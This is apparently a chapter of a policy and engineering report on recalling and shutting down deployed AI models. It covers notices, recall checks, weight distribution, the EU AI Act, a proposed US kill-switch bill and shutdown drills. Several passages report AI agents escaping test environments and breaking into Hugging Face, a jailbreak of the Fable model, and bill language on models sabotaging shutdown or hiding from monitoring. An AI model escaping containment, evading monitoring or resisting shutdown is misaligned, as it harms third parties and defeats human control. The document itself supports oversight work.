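> URGENT: SHUTDOWN of Courier 3.2, all regions. Since 3 June this version has sometimes given customers' home addresses to other people. We closed our endpoint at 14:00 UTC today. If you run your own copy, stop it now. Keep your logs and check replies sent since 3 June. We have tested version 3.1, and it does not have this fault. If you supply the model to others, forward this message today. Reply STOPPED, NEVER USED or NEED HELP.

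Deployers can use the date to work out which replies to check. They need the instruction to keep logs because some people will react at first by deleting everything. Asking for "never used" as well as "stopped" lets the laboratory cross off accounts that never used the system and concentrate on those that haven't replied.

### An e-mail, a status page or an error

| | Who receives it | When | What it misses |
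|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | The people on the list | Before or during the shutdown | Unlisted users, and people who have left or don't read it |
| Status page | Anyone who looks | Before or during the shutdown | Everyone who has no reason to look |
| Error from the system | Every program that calls the model | Only after the shutdown | Copies that run elsewhere, and programs that don't call until later |

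Of the three, only an error reaches users nobody knew about, but it goes to their software, and a person sees it only if the software reports it. The wording therefore matters a great deal. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer says requests to a Gemma 3 model worked one day and failed the next. The error said the model was not found or not supported, and suggested listing the available models. The developer asked whether Google had ended support, since the model still appeared on a page showing usage limits, and another developer asked Google to fix it. They may have missed an earlier announcement, but the error gave no reason, date or replacement, so they could not tell whether the model had been removed or there was a fault. Fable's error in June at least named a substitute and linked to an explanation.

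The FDA recommends a website only as an additional way to notify customers, and the same applies to a status page. A provider can easily use a status page alongside e-mail and error messages. The e-mail gives instructions, the status page shows the current state to people who have noticed a problem, and the error message alerts anyone the e-mail didn't reach.

### Notices that customers receive but don't follow

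In November 2025 the US company ByHeart recalled its infant formula because of a botulism outbreak. Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons kept selling it for days or weeks after the recall notice of 11 November, according to FDA warning letters described by Aleccia (2025). Food Safety News' *FDA warns retailers who failed to pull recalled ByHeart formula* (2025) reports that inspectors found the formula in Target stores in 20 states. According to the letter to Kroger, quoted in lawyer Bill Marler's blog post *Is ByHeart Formula still on Store Shelves?*, the FDA sent seven follow-up e-mails between 20 November and 8 December and received no evidence that Kroger had corrected the problem. The outbreak put 51 infants in hospital, according to Quality Assurance Magazine, but that figure covers the whole outbreak, so it doesn't show how many cases faster removal from stores would have prevented.

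The notices had reached these retailers, so a better contact list would not have helped. If contacts work 90% of the time and only 90% of the people who get the notice act on it, the share of final users who stop using the laboratory's model falls from 73% to 53%.

Companies look for this problem with effectiveness checks, contacting customers again to find out whether they received, understood and followed the notice. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* reproduces the federal rule, which has five levels of checking: all customers, more than 10% of them, 10%, 2% or none. For some foods, the law requires companies to have a written recall plan that includes these checks, as eCFR's *Recall plan* shows.

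A small sample can show that a recall is failing, but it won't find every copy still running. If 5% of 1,000 businesses have left the model on, checking 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 100 has a 99% chance. Either sample would miss most of the 50 running copies. A laboratory should therefore check every business if the fault is dangerous, but can use a sample if the fault is minor, such as a chatbot that swears.

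The FDA also asks companies to report regularly on how a recall is going. According to eCFR's *Recall status reports*, the reports cover how many customers the company notified, how many did and didn't reply, how many units it has accounted for, and what the checks found. Companies usually report every two to four weeks, which is far too slow for an AI shutdown, but a laboratory could update the same tally hourly. Suppose that 790 of the 1,000 businesses reply that they have stopped the model, 80 reply that they never used it, and 130 don't reply. The laboratory checks 79 of the 790 and finds four copies still running, which suggests about 40 among all 790. Including the 130 that didn't reply, as many as 170 businesses may still be using the model, although the 790 replies alone would suggest that the shutdown was nearly finished.

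### Tracing by batch and practising a recall

Manufacturers put lot codes on products so that they can recall one bad batch and leave the rest on sale. The FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022) recommends that companies use codes that link each lot to its production records, and keep distribution records for longer than the product is likely to be in use.

The nearest equivalent for a model is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. A company can search its machines for a model file by its hash, even if somebody has renamed the file. This search finds only exact copies, so fine-tuned and compressed versions need their own hashes and a record of the model they were made from.

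Recording only a model's code is often not enough, because the fault may lie elsewhere. At the hospital with the referral model, an update to the text converter caused the wrong marks, and the model had not changed. If the hospital records the versions of the model, the converter and the prompt with every output, it can list the affected letters instead of rereading everything since the last entry in the change log.

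The FDA warns companies against quietly removing a recalled product from a shop or a doctor's office. Shop staff who don't know about the recall may put returned goods back on the shelf, or bring out more from the storeroom. A doctor who doesn't know can't watch for harm in patients who have already taken the drug. Similarly, if a provider remotely disables a deployer's copy of an AI system without telling anyone, an engineer may mistake the shutdown for a fault and restore the model from a backup, and nobody will check what it did before it stopped.

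The FDA suggests that companies whose recalls would be complicated run practice recalls and measure the results. A laboratory can do this without switching anything off. It picks one version at random, asks staff to find every copy, and sends each contact a test message that requires a reply. It then measures the share of copies found within an hour and the share of contacts who reply within a day. Contacts who don't reply to the test probably won't reply in an emergency either.

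### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The best figures on recalling AI come from AI-enabled medical devices. Under US law, a recall includes correcting a product where it is, for instance by repairing its software, so a recalled device may never leave the hospital. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked the 950 such devices that the FDA had cleared against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. The paper counted each combination of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault can appear several times.

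At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 events (59.3%) were unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. Some of the 108 had presumably only just begun. The FDA considers ending a recall once all possible replies are in and it is reasonable to assume that the company has removed or corrected the product. A recall may therefore stay open because devices are missing, customers haven't replied or the paperwork is late. Some hospitals may have gone more than three years without knowing whether their devices still had the fault.

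Part of the difficulty is scale, because a manufacturer can't quickly phone the users of thousands of units. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the events, which covered 935,063 units, or about 8,600 per event.

Two other studies give similar recall rates. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found them for 40 of its devices (5.8%). Software problems caused 85 of the 113 recalls in the second study, including some in which scans were lost or went to several patients.

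Lee and colleagues note that they could not count software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so the share of AI devices that ever need correcting is probably higher than the one in twenty or so that were recalled. In the data of Ren and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that are purely software. Pure software may have fewer faults, but its makers can also fix it with an ordinary update that never enters the recall database. If such updates explain the gap, the recall figures mainly describe the harder cases, and an AI model at a provider's own endpoint should be much quicker to deal with.

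### Copies out of the provider's reach

A provider can't switch off a model that runs on someone else's machine unless it arranged to do so beforehand. After Google removed Gemma from AI Studio in autumn 2025, developers could still download the weights, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, a repost of a news report. Google did not attempt a recall, so the case can't show how well one would have worked.

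After people have downloaded a model's weights, the provider can stop offering the files, which prevents further downloads from its own site. It can also ask other websites to remove their copies, publish the hashes so that companies can search their machines, and release a corrected version with a warning. These further steps depend on others cooperating. If 60% of the people who have a copy act on the warning, an accidental fault does roughly 60% less harm. Deliberate misuse hardly falls, because the people misusing the model ignore the warning. Controls built into the weights don't solve this, because further training can remove them.

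A provider has more control over models on phones and other devices, because it usually supplies the software around them. It can send an update, as Apple did with its news summaries, but some people install updates late or never. It could also design the software to stop unless it renews a permit every seven days. If the provider stops issuing permits and the renewal dates are evenly spread, half the devices stop within three and a half days and the rest by the end of the week. But a phone that has been offline for more than a week would lose the feature even if the provider hadn't withdrawn it. That is tolerable for news summaries but not for a medical device in a remote clinic, which would need a longer permit or a fallback that works offline.

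Customers who run a model on their own servers normally have a contract with the provider. The contract can require them to keep an inventory, name two contacts, stop the model within a fixed time and prove they have done so. But some customers run the model themselves precisely so that nobody outside can switch it off. They may accept a duty to respond to a notice but refuse a remote switch, so the provider must rely on effectiveness checks.

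### The case for open release

People who download a model can keep using it after its provider withdraws it. The customers who lost Fable in an evening and the users who lost GPT-4o in August 2025 had no part in the decisions that ended their access. VentureBeat treated Gemma's removal as a warning to developers about how quickly they can lose access to a model. One developer in the forum thread about Gemma 3 wanted the older models to stay because they often did their tasks perfectly, and could have kept using them with a downloaded copy.

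A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep the exact version it tested, and patients' letters never have to leave the building. Researchers with their own copy can repeat a study years later. Even a recall that worked perfectly would have a limited effect, because people could switch to a similar model that is still available. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that restricting open models without also controlling the hardware just moves the risk elsewhere.

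The main argument against open release is that it can't be undone if someone later finds a serious fault. A provider can reduce this risk by first offering the model only through its own endpoint and releasing the weights later. The medical figures give a rough idea of how long it might wait. Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of recall events began within a year of clearance, and the other study's median of 458 days suggests a similar pace. If AI models behaved like these devices, about half of the faults that lead to a recall would emerge within 15 months, while the provider could still switch the model off. The comparison is loose because medical devices do narrow tasks and people rarely try to misuse them. Both studies also had limited follow-up on newer devices, so they missed some late recalls, and the true share is probably below half.

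Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the worst thing the model could plausibly do. For a small model that sometimes invents biographies, 15 months without the weights would probably harm developers more than it benefited anyone else. For a model that can break into other organisations' systems, a long delay is much easier to justify, and so is never releasing the weights.

Providers that do release weights could ask people to leave an e-mail address when they download them. Some people, including anyone planning misuse, would refuse or give a false one. But a hospital that wants to hear about faults has good reason to give a real address, and at the moment it may have to learn about them from the news.

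## What laws require

A law can require a company to be able to stop its AI system, to stop it when something is wrong, or to stop it when an official orders it to. A law can impose any one of these duties without the others. For example, it may require a company to build an off switch but let the company decide when to use it. A company may also have to obey an order that its controls can't carry out exactly. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable, and Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone.

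The EU's AI Act is in force and applies in stages. The AI Kill Switch Act is only a bill before the US Congress.

| Duty | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to stop | Article 14, for high-risk systems | Yes, for the largest companies |
| Stop when something is wrong | Article 20 for providers and Article 26 for deployers of high-risk systems | No, the company only has to report the incident |
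| Obey an order | Article 93, for general-purpose models; national authorities have powers over other systems | Yes, after certain incidents |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Providers of high-risk systems must supply them in a form that lets the people overseeing them interrupt them "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The system must then halt "in a safe state", which is harder to achieve. The hospital's referral model can halt safely only if a nurse is already reading the letters, and the provider can't supply that nurse. Article 14 lets the provider leave some oversight measures to the deployer, as long as the provider identifies them before putting the system on the market.

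A system that can be stopped only by redeploying it would probably break this rule, because the person overseeing it usually can't build and release software. But the people overseeing a system need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a slower procedure is enough for a system that does harm slowly. Article 14 also concerns the person overseeing one deployer's system, and doesn't require the provider to be able to stop every deployer's copy at once.

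Article 20 requires the provider to act "immediately" once it has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules. This duty applies even if the system has caused no harm. The provider can correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, so a provider that can fix a fault quickly need not switch the system off. If the system also presents a risk, broadly one to health, safety or fundamental rights, the European Commission's text requires the provider to investigate the causes immediately, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the risk. The provider must also inform the national authorities that supervise the system.

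Deployers must suspend their use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present such a risk, and must inform the provider or distributor and the authority "without undue delay", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 26 also requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

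If the hospital's referral model counts as high-risk, the engineer's runbook would satisfy much of Article 26, since she may switch the model off alone and she saves the evidence first. But its messages go only to doctors, the GP service and two managers. The hospital would also have to tell the model's provider and the authority, and a patient who arrived unable to move her legs might well make this a serious incident. Somebody has to make those calls that night, so the hospital's general policy should name that person. The runbook's trigger may also be too lenient during office hours, when it allows one urgent letter with a green mark before anyone acts. If that single mistake gave staff reason to suspect a risk, the duty to suspend would begin before the runbook's threshold was reached.

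### When the EU duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through a package of amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's general starting date was six days later, on 2 August. The new dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, except the date for Article 93, which comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

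| Articles | What they cover | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 20 and 26 | Systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| 14, 20 and 26 | High-risk systems built into products that other EU safety laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |
| 93 | General-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |

Until December 2027 at the earliest, a European hospital that leaves a faulty ranking model running does not breach Article 26, although it may breach other laws on patient safety. Providers also have until then to add a stop function. That is plenty of time to add a setting on a web server, but perhaps not to modify a device that needs a new safety assessment after every change.

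### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the language model inside the parcel assistant, can do many different tasks. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict such a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request measures that reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. The clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition, even though those steps are more drastic.

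Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets the word "request" in Article 93 to mean that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can require a provider to act, with withdrawal or recall as the most extreme case. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) similarly reports that the Office can demand corrective steps and issue fines.

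It is less clear what recalling a model would involve, because the Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall refer to AI systems, while Article 93 refers to models. If the same definitions apply to models, a recall would include disabling the model for businesses that already use it. A provider that wanted to resist could argue that it only had to close its endpoint to new customers.

The Commission has not publicly requested a withdrawal or recall. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some about model security and the monitoring of models in use. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary tool, which the Office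 can follow with its own evaluation of a model if the answers are insufficient.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

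Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. That is a reasonable reading of the Act's purpose, since a break-in by an agent harms an organisation whether or not the model was for sale, though a court may still find it too broad.

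Article 93 seems poorly suited to emergencies. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments offered there binding and close the case. The Office does not have to hold this dialogue, so it could in principle move faster, but it was still assessing replies more than four months after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

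*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, claims that no current rule requires developers of powerful models to maintain a working ability to intervene. If that is right, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, two state laws for developers of the most advanced models, requires any ability to shut a model down. Lieu is sponsoring the bill and has an interest in showing a gap in the law, and the press release doesn't name either state law.

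Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026 with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system or something that incorporates one. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.
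- It makes that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

The parcel company would fall far below the revenue limit. A cloud company that resells a laboratory's model could itself be covered, which would help because the laboratory can't shut down the reseller's endpoint. A company that only publishes weights for download might not be covered, since it hosts no service. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year and could consider how companies release their weights.

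Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would have to issue rules requiring this within 90 days of the law's enactment. Voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would not be due until 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to build the controls about three months before the government published its advice.

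Under the bill, the Secretary only has to consider requiring graduated measures, along with the risk that they could disrupt critical infrastructure. The measures include slowing the model or limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term that O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. Anadolu Agency goes further than the bill's text by listing several of these measures as ones companies would have to be able to take.

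An emergency order would follow these steps:

1. The Secretary, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, decides that there has been a "covered incident", after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. "As soon as practicable", the company preserves the weights and usage data, tells operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
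4. The government checks this, for instance by an audit or an inspection, and reports to Congress on the incident and the order.
5. The company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as refusal. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A covered incident must occur outside structured testing. It can be sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, the system hiding from monitoring, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage, or a "loss-of-control scenario". The last category is very broad because it covers a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm.

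The bill contains no general duty to stop a system without an order. A company that learned of a covered incident would have 15 days to report it, and the bill would allow it to keep the model running until an order came. If a model were actively doing damage, the government would learn of it before the deadline only if the company reported early or someone else reported it.

Breaking the general rules carries a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and breaking the rules on emergency orders carries one of up to $20 million a day. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so defying an order could cost it more than 14 times that. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine is about 15% of daily revenue. A very large company could therefore afford to ignore an order for a while, although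 the government could also ask a court to intervene. A minor violation or technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

The bill is still in committee. It had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, according to the commercial tracker PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the bill hasn't passed by then, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects should improve in January, when Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership and his party takes control of Congress. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For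 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

### Would the bill have covered the cases behind it?

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and the Fable suspension, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", but it is doubtful that the bill fits either event.

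Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal test, whereas a covered incident must occur outside red-teaming (tests in which people attack a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing. The breach also involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer for the government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. The Commission official made much the same argument about the AI Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the agent as combining the unreleased model with one of OpenAI's GPT models, which weakens the point about release. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence saying that an incident is covered once it affects anyone outside the test.

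In the Fable case, Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Nobody had died and the model had not resisted a shutdown, so the government would have had to argue that a model was pursuing an unintended goal when it helped a user find software vulnerabilities against its developer's wishes. The broad definition might allow that argument, though the researchers' work was arguably testing too.

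### Misuse and a false baseline

The sponsors mainly argue that a government should not discover during an emergency that a company can't switch its model off. Their supporters add that good controls help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown ability. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but voters weren't choosing between different shutdown triggers or appeal rules.

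Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, thinks officials are far more likely to misuse a government kill switch than to stop an attack with it. He considers such a switch especially dangerous for an information technology because it could harm free speech. According to Reason, backers of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" dropped it partly over similar fears.

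The bill's wording partly supports this objection. An official who disliked a company would not have to wait for a disaster, since a loss-of-control scenario can count even if nobody is harmed. Even if the company petitioned at once, the model could be off for five days before the company got its first answer, or a week if it took the full 48 hours to petition. But the government suspended Fable for almost 19 days without this law, and the bill would at least require a specified kind of incident, a report to Congress and a route to court. However, it leaves the export laws unchanged, so officials could still use those instead. The bill would protect companies much better if it made its own procedure the only way to order a shutdown of this kind.

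Thierer also worries about "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. Whether that happens depends on the controls they already have. Even a low minimum is an improvement for a company without a reliable switch. A company whose controls exceed the minimum might spend less on them, but it would still have its own reasons to avoid another incident. OpenAI built Control Room with no such law in force, though only after serious incidents. Neither side offers evidence on how companies respond to minimum rules for shutdown. The bill partly addresses the problem by having the Secretary renew the rules every year.

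Thierer also notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems. The bill's definition of a covered company isn't limited to American firms, but an order would be very hard to enforce on servers in China.

### What should justify an order

When Anthropic disabled Fable, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Its objection was to the standard. It argued that a narrow jailbreak, one that works only for particular requests, should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

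1. The government ordered the suspension because somebody had found a narrow jailbreak.
2. Every safeguard now in use, at any company, is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.
3. So if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would halt nearly all new releases of the most advanced models.

The conclusion follows if the first step is a complete account of the government's reasons, but nobody outside the government can check whether it is. The directive cited national security authorities and, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern. The rest of the account comes from Anthropic's understanding of what officials told it and from unnamed officials who told reporters that the danger was real. The government may have cared less about the jailbreak than about the underlying model, which Fable shares with Mythos 5. In that case, a jailbreak of a much weaker model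 would not justify an order, and most releases could go ahead.

Anthropic's answer was that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration had shown.

This comparison is a sensible test for a single model, but it fails if every company relies on it. Suppose five models can all help with the same attack. Withdrawing any one of them achieves almost nothing, so each passes the test, although withdrawing all five would make the attack much harder. A better standard would compare the model with what would remain available if the government treated similar models alike. The test also measures only what people have demonstrated so far. A jailbreak that exposes minor flaws at first may expose serious ones within days, once more people have worked on it.

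The amount of evidence needed to order a model's suspension could depend on how long the order lasts. A government might suspend a model for three days on a credible report, but need an independent technical evaluation to keep it off for longer. This would limit the harm from a mistaken order and give officials a reason to finish the evaluation.

Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The AI Kill Switch Act would provide the statute and an appeal. It would not require the Secretary to publish the evidence or have it independently checked, and disclosure laws would not apply to non-public information that companies submit. In the EU, the Commission can first evaluate a model and talk to the provider, but the article on withdrawal requires neither step. Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as an escalation in the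 use of export controls. Those controls remain the only power that either government is publicly known to have used to take a leading model away from its users.

### No maximum time to disable

None of these texts sets a maximum time to disable a system. Article 20 requires the provider to act "immediately", and the AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to confirm a shutdown "as soon as practicable". Article 26 requires others to be informed "without undue delay" but doesn't specify how quickly use must be suspended. Articles 14 and 93 contain no time limit either. Other parts of the AI Act cover national authorities' orders and may set their own deadlines.

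One customer got its first error 4 hours and 38 minutes after the government's written directive to Anthropic. Anthropic could argue that this was as soon as practicable, because it had to work out what the government wanted. A critic could reply that a company with a rehearsed procedure would have needed one hour. Neither text would settle the argument, and both leave open whether the time ends when the company closes its own endpoint or when the last reseller does.

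Legislators have good reason not to set a single shutdown deadline in law. A one-hour limit would be easy to meet for a chatbot at a single endpoint, far too slow for a trading program like Knight Capital's, and impossible to meet for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Legislators could instead require each company to declare a maximum shutdown time for each system and show that it can meet it. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow this, since the Secretary could include the requirement in the rules on shutdown ability.

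The bill's penalties would also need adjusting, because they accrue per day of violation. A company required to switch off a model within an hour could face the same maximum fine for taking two hours as for taking twenty.

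## How readiness is tested, and how ready organisations are

If a company says it can switch a system off within an hour, the only direct proof is to switch it off and time it. Simpler tests are worth doing first, because they find many faults without disturbing anyone.

### What a plan, a meeting, a trial and a live test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the written plan | Whether it names a switch, a person and a fallback | Whether any of them works |
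| Talking the plan through at a table | Two people who each expect the other to decide; a fallback team that has never heard of the plan | Commands that fail, and how long anything takes |
| Trying the switch on a test system | Whether the surrounding software copes when the AI is off | Differences from the live system, such as permissions, traffic and forgotten copies |
| Using the switch on the live system | Real times, and whether the fallback does the work | How people behave when the danger is real, and faults that need rare conditions |

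Suppose the parcel company's managers spend an hour talking through their plan. One of them reads out a scenario in which the assistant swears at a customer at nine on a Saturday evening. Under the plan, the engineer would change the setting. The head of customer service then mentions that her staff go home at eight, which reveals that the company has no fallback in the evening. But nobody in the meeting knows that in March an administrator removed the engineer's permission to edit the setting. A trial on the test system won't reveal this either, because her account still has full rights there. She will find out only when she tries to change the setting on the live system.

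A kill switch that has worked repeatedly on a live system can still fail in a rare case. Cloudflare's engineers had used theirs several times before it caused an outage when they applied it to a kind of rule nobody had tried it on.

A company can also test new monitoring on an old incident. According to Axios, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than a drill because the people who improved the monitoring already knew what the agents had done, and because the result covers only detection. OpenAI's staff had received related alerts from 27 June and let the evaluations continue, so an earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

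Outsiders who invent their own attacks are a harder test of whether an organisation notices problems. METR, a nonprofit that researches AI risks, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios. Anthropic has patched some of them.

### Running a live drill

Large internet companies already run live drills for other kinds of failure. Google holds a yearly exercise called Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, in which staff deliberately cause failures and see whether their colleagues can keep services running. An AI shutdown drill applies the same idea to one system and one switch. For the hospital's referral model, it could go like this:

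1. Set the pass mark. The clinical safety officer writes down that the model must be off at both sites within 30 minutes. She also sets a limit for abandoning the drill, such as an urgent letter that nobody has read after 15 minutes.
2. Choose a quiet hour. At 6:30 on a Tuesday morning only about three letters an hour arrive, and the day's engineers will soon be at work if something breaks.
3. Tell those affected. The nurse coordinator, the doctors on call, the out-of-hours GP service and the eye clinic hear about it the day before. The engineer who will do the work knows only that a drill will take place that week.
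4. Give the runbook to someone who didn't write it. Its author would fill in a missing step from memory without noticing the gap. He watches, and speaks only if a patient could come to harm.
5. Plant a warning. A colleague phones the engineer about a wrong mark on a test patient's letter, and the clock starts.
6. Time each interval. An observer writes down when each of the five intervals ends, from noticing to confirming.
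7. Check the fallback. The model stays off for half an hour while a nurse reads the letters. The observer adds two test letters, one with the urgent symptom on its second page, and sees whether the nurse pages the doctor.
8. Switch the model back on. The engineer confirms that both sites mark a test letter correctly and that every setting matches the copy she saved beforehand.
9. Correct the runbook the same day and write the new date at the top.

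The pass mark has to be set before the test, because otherwise people can choose one that fits the result. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, requires the same of any test that measures a failure rate.

Testing in a quiet hour protects patients but makes the fallback look better than it is. The hospital can instead test the nurses at full load with the model still running. For an hour on a Monday morning, the booking office hides the model's colours and two nurses read all 24 letters. The model still pages the doctor about any letter it marks red. If the nurses fall behind, the hospital turns the colours back on.

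The drill measures the time for acting, spreading and confirming fairly well, but it underestimates the time for noticing and deciding. The engineer is expecting a call that week, and nobody will blame her for switching off a model when her managers have asked her to. In a real incident she might wait for a second complaint. The hospital should therefore treat her times for noticing and deciding as a best case. Leaving the day unannounced makes the time for noticing more realistic, but the hospital can learn how readily staff decide only from real alarms.

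### What to record

The times alone can be misleading, because an off switch may work quickly while the fallback fails or a forgotten copy of the system keeps running. Below are invented results for drills on the hospital's three systems, with all times in minutes.

| | Website assistant | Notes tool | Referral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set beforehand | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Noticing | 7 | 5 | 3 |
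| Deciding | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Acting | 1 | 68 | 9 |
| Spreading | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Confirming | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **Time to disable** | **16** | **85** | **23** |
| Known copies confirmed off | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Work the fallback handled correctly | 11 of 12 calls | 9 of 9 notes | 4 of 4 letters |
| Contacts who answered the message | 2 of 2 | 14 of 20 | 5 of 6 |
| Steps missing from the runbook | 0 | 3 | 1 |
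| Time to switch back on | 2 | 12 | 19 |
| **Result** | **Pass** | **Fail** | **Pass** |

The notes tool failed the drill because the engineer could not log in promptly to switch it off. The switch is on the provider's administration page, which sends a security code to the phone of one person in the medical records department, and he was on holiday. The engineer spent most of the 68 minutes on the provider's helpline. If the hospital had recorded only the total of 85 minutes, it might have blamed slow servers. Because it timed each interval, it knows that a second login would probably bring the tool well within its limit, and it can repeat the drill to check.

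The number of copies includes only known copies, so a perfect score doesn't rule out unlisted ones. A practice recall tests for them separately.

### How much a pass proves, and for how long

One successful drill proves surprisingly little about how often a switch fails. After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

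The limit is 95% after one successful trial and still 53% after four. Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 trials without a failure to bring the limit below 10%, 299 to bring it below 1% and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. A hospital that ran four live drills a year would need more than seven years to reach 29.

Engineers can automate trials on a test system, and one every night gives 29 in a month. But the resulting limit applies only to the test system, and these trials won't reveal problems such as a login code being sent to someone on holiday. It makes sense to use frequent automated trials to look for software faults, and occasional live drills to look for problems with permissions, people and forgotten copies. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so thirty drills held at quiet times don't show what would happen during a network failure.

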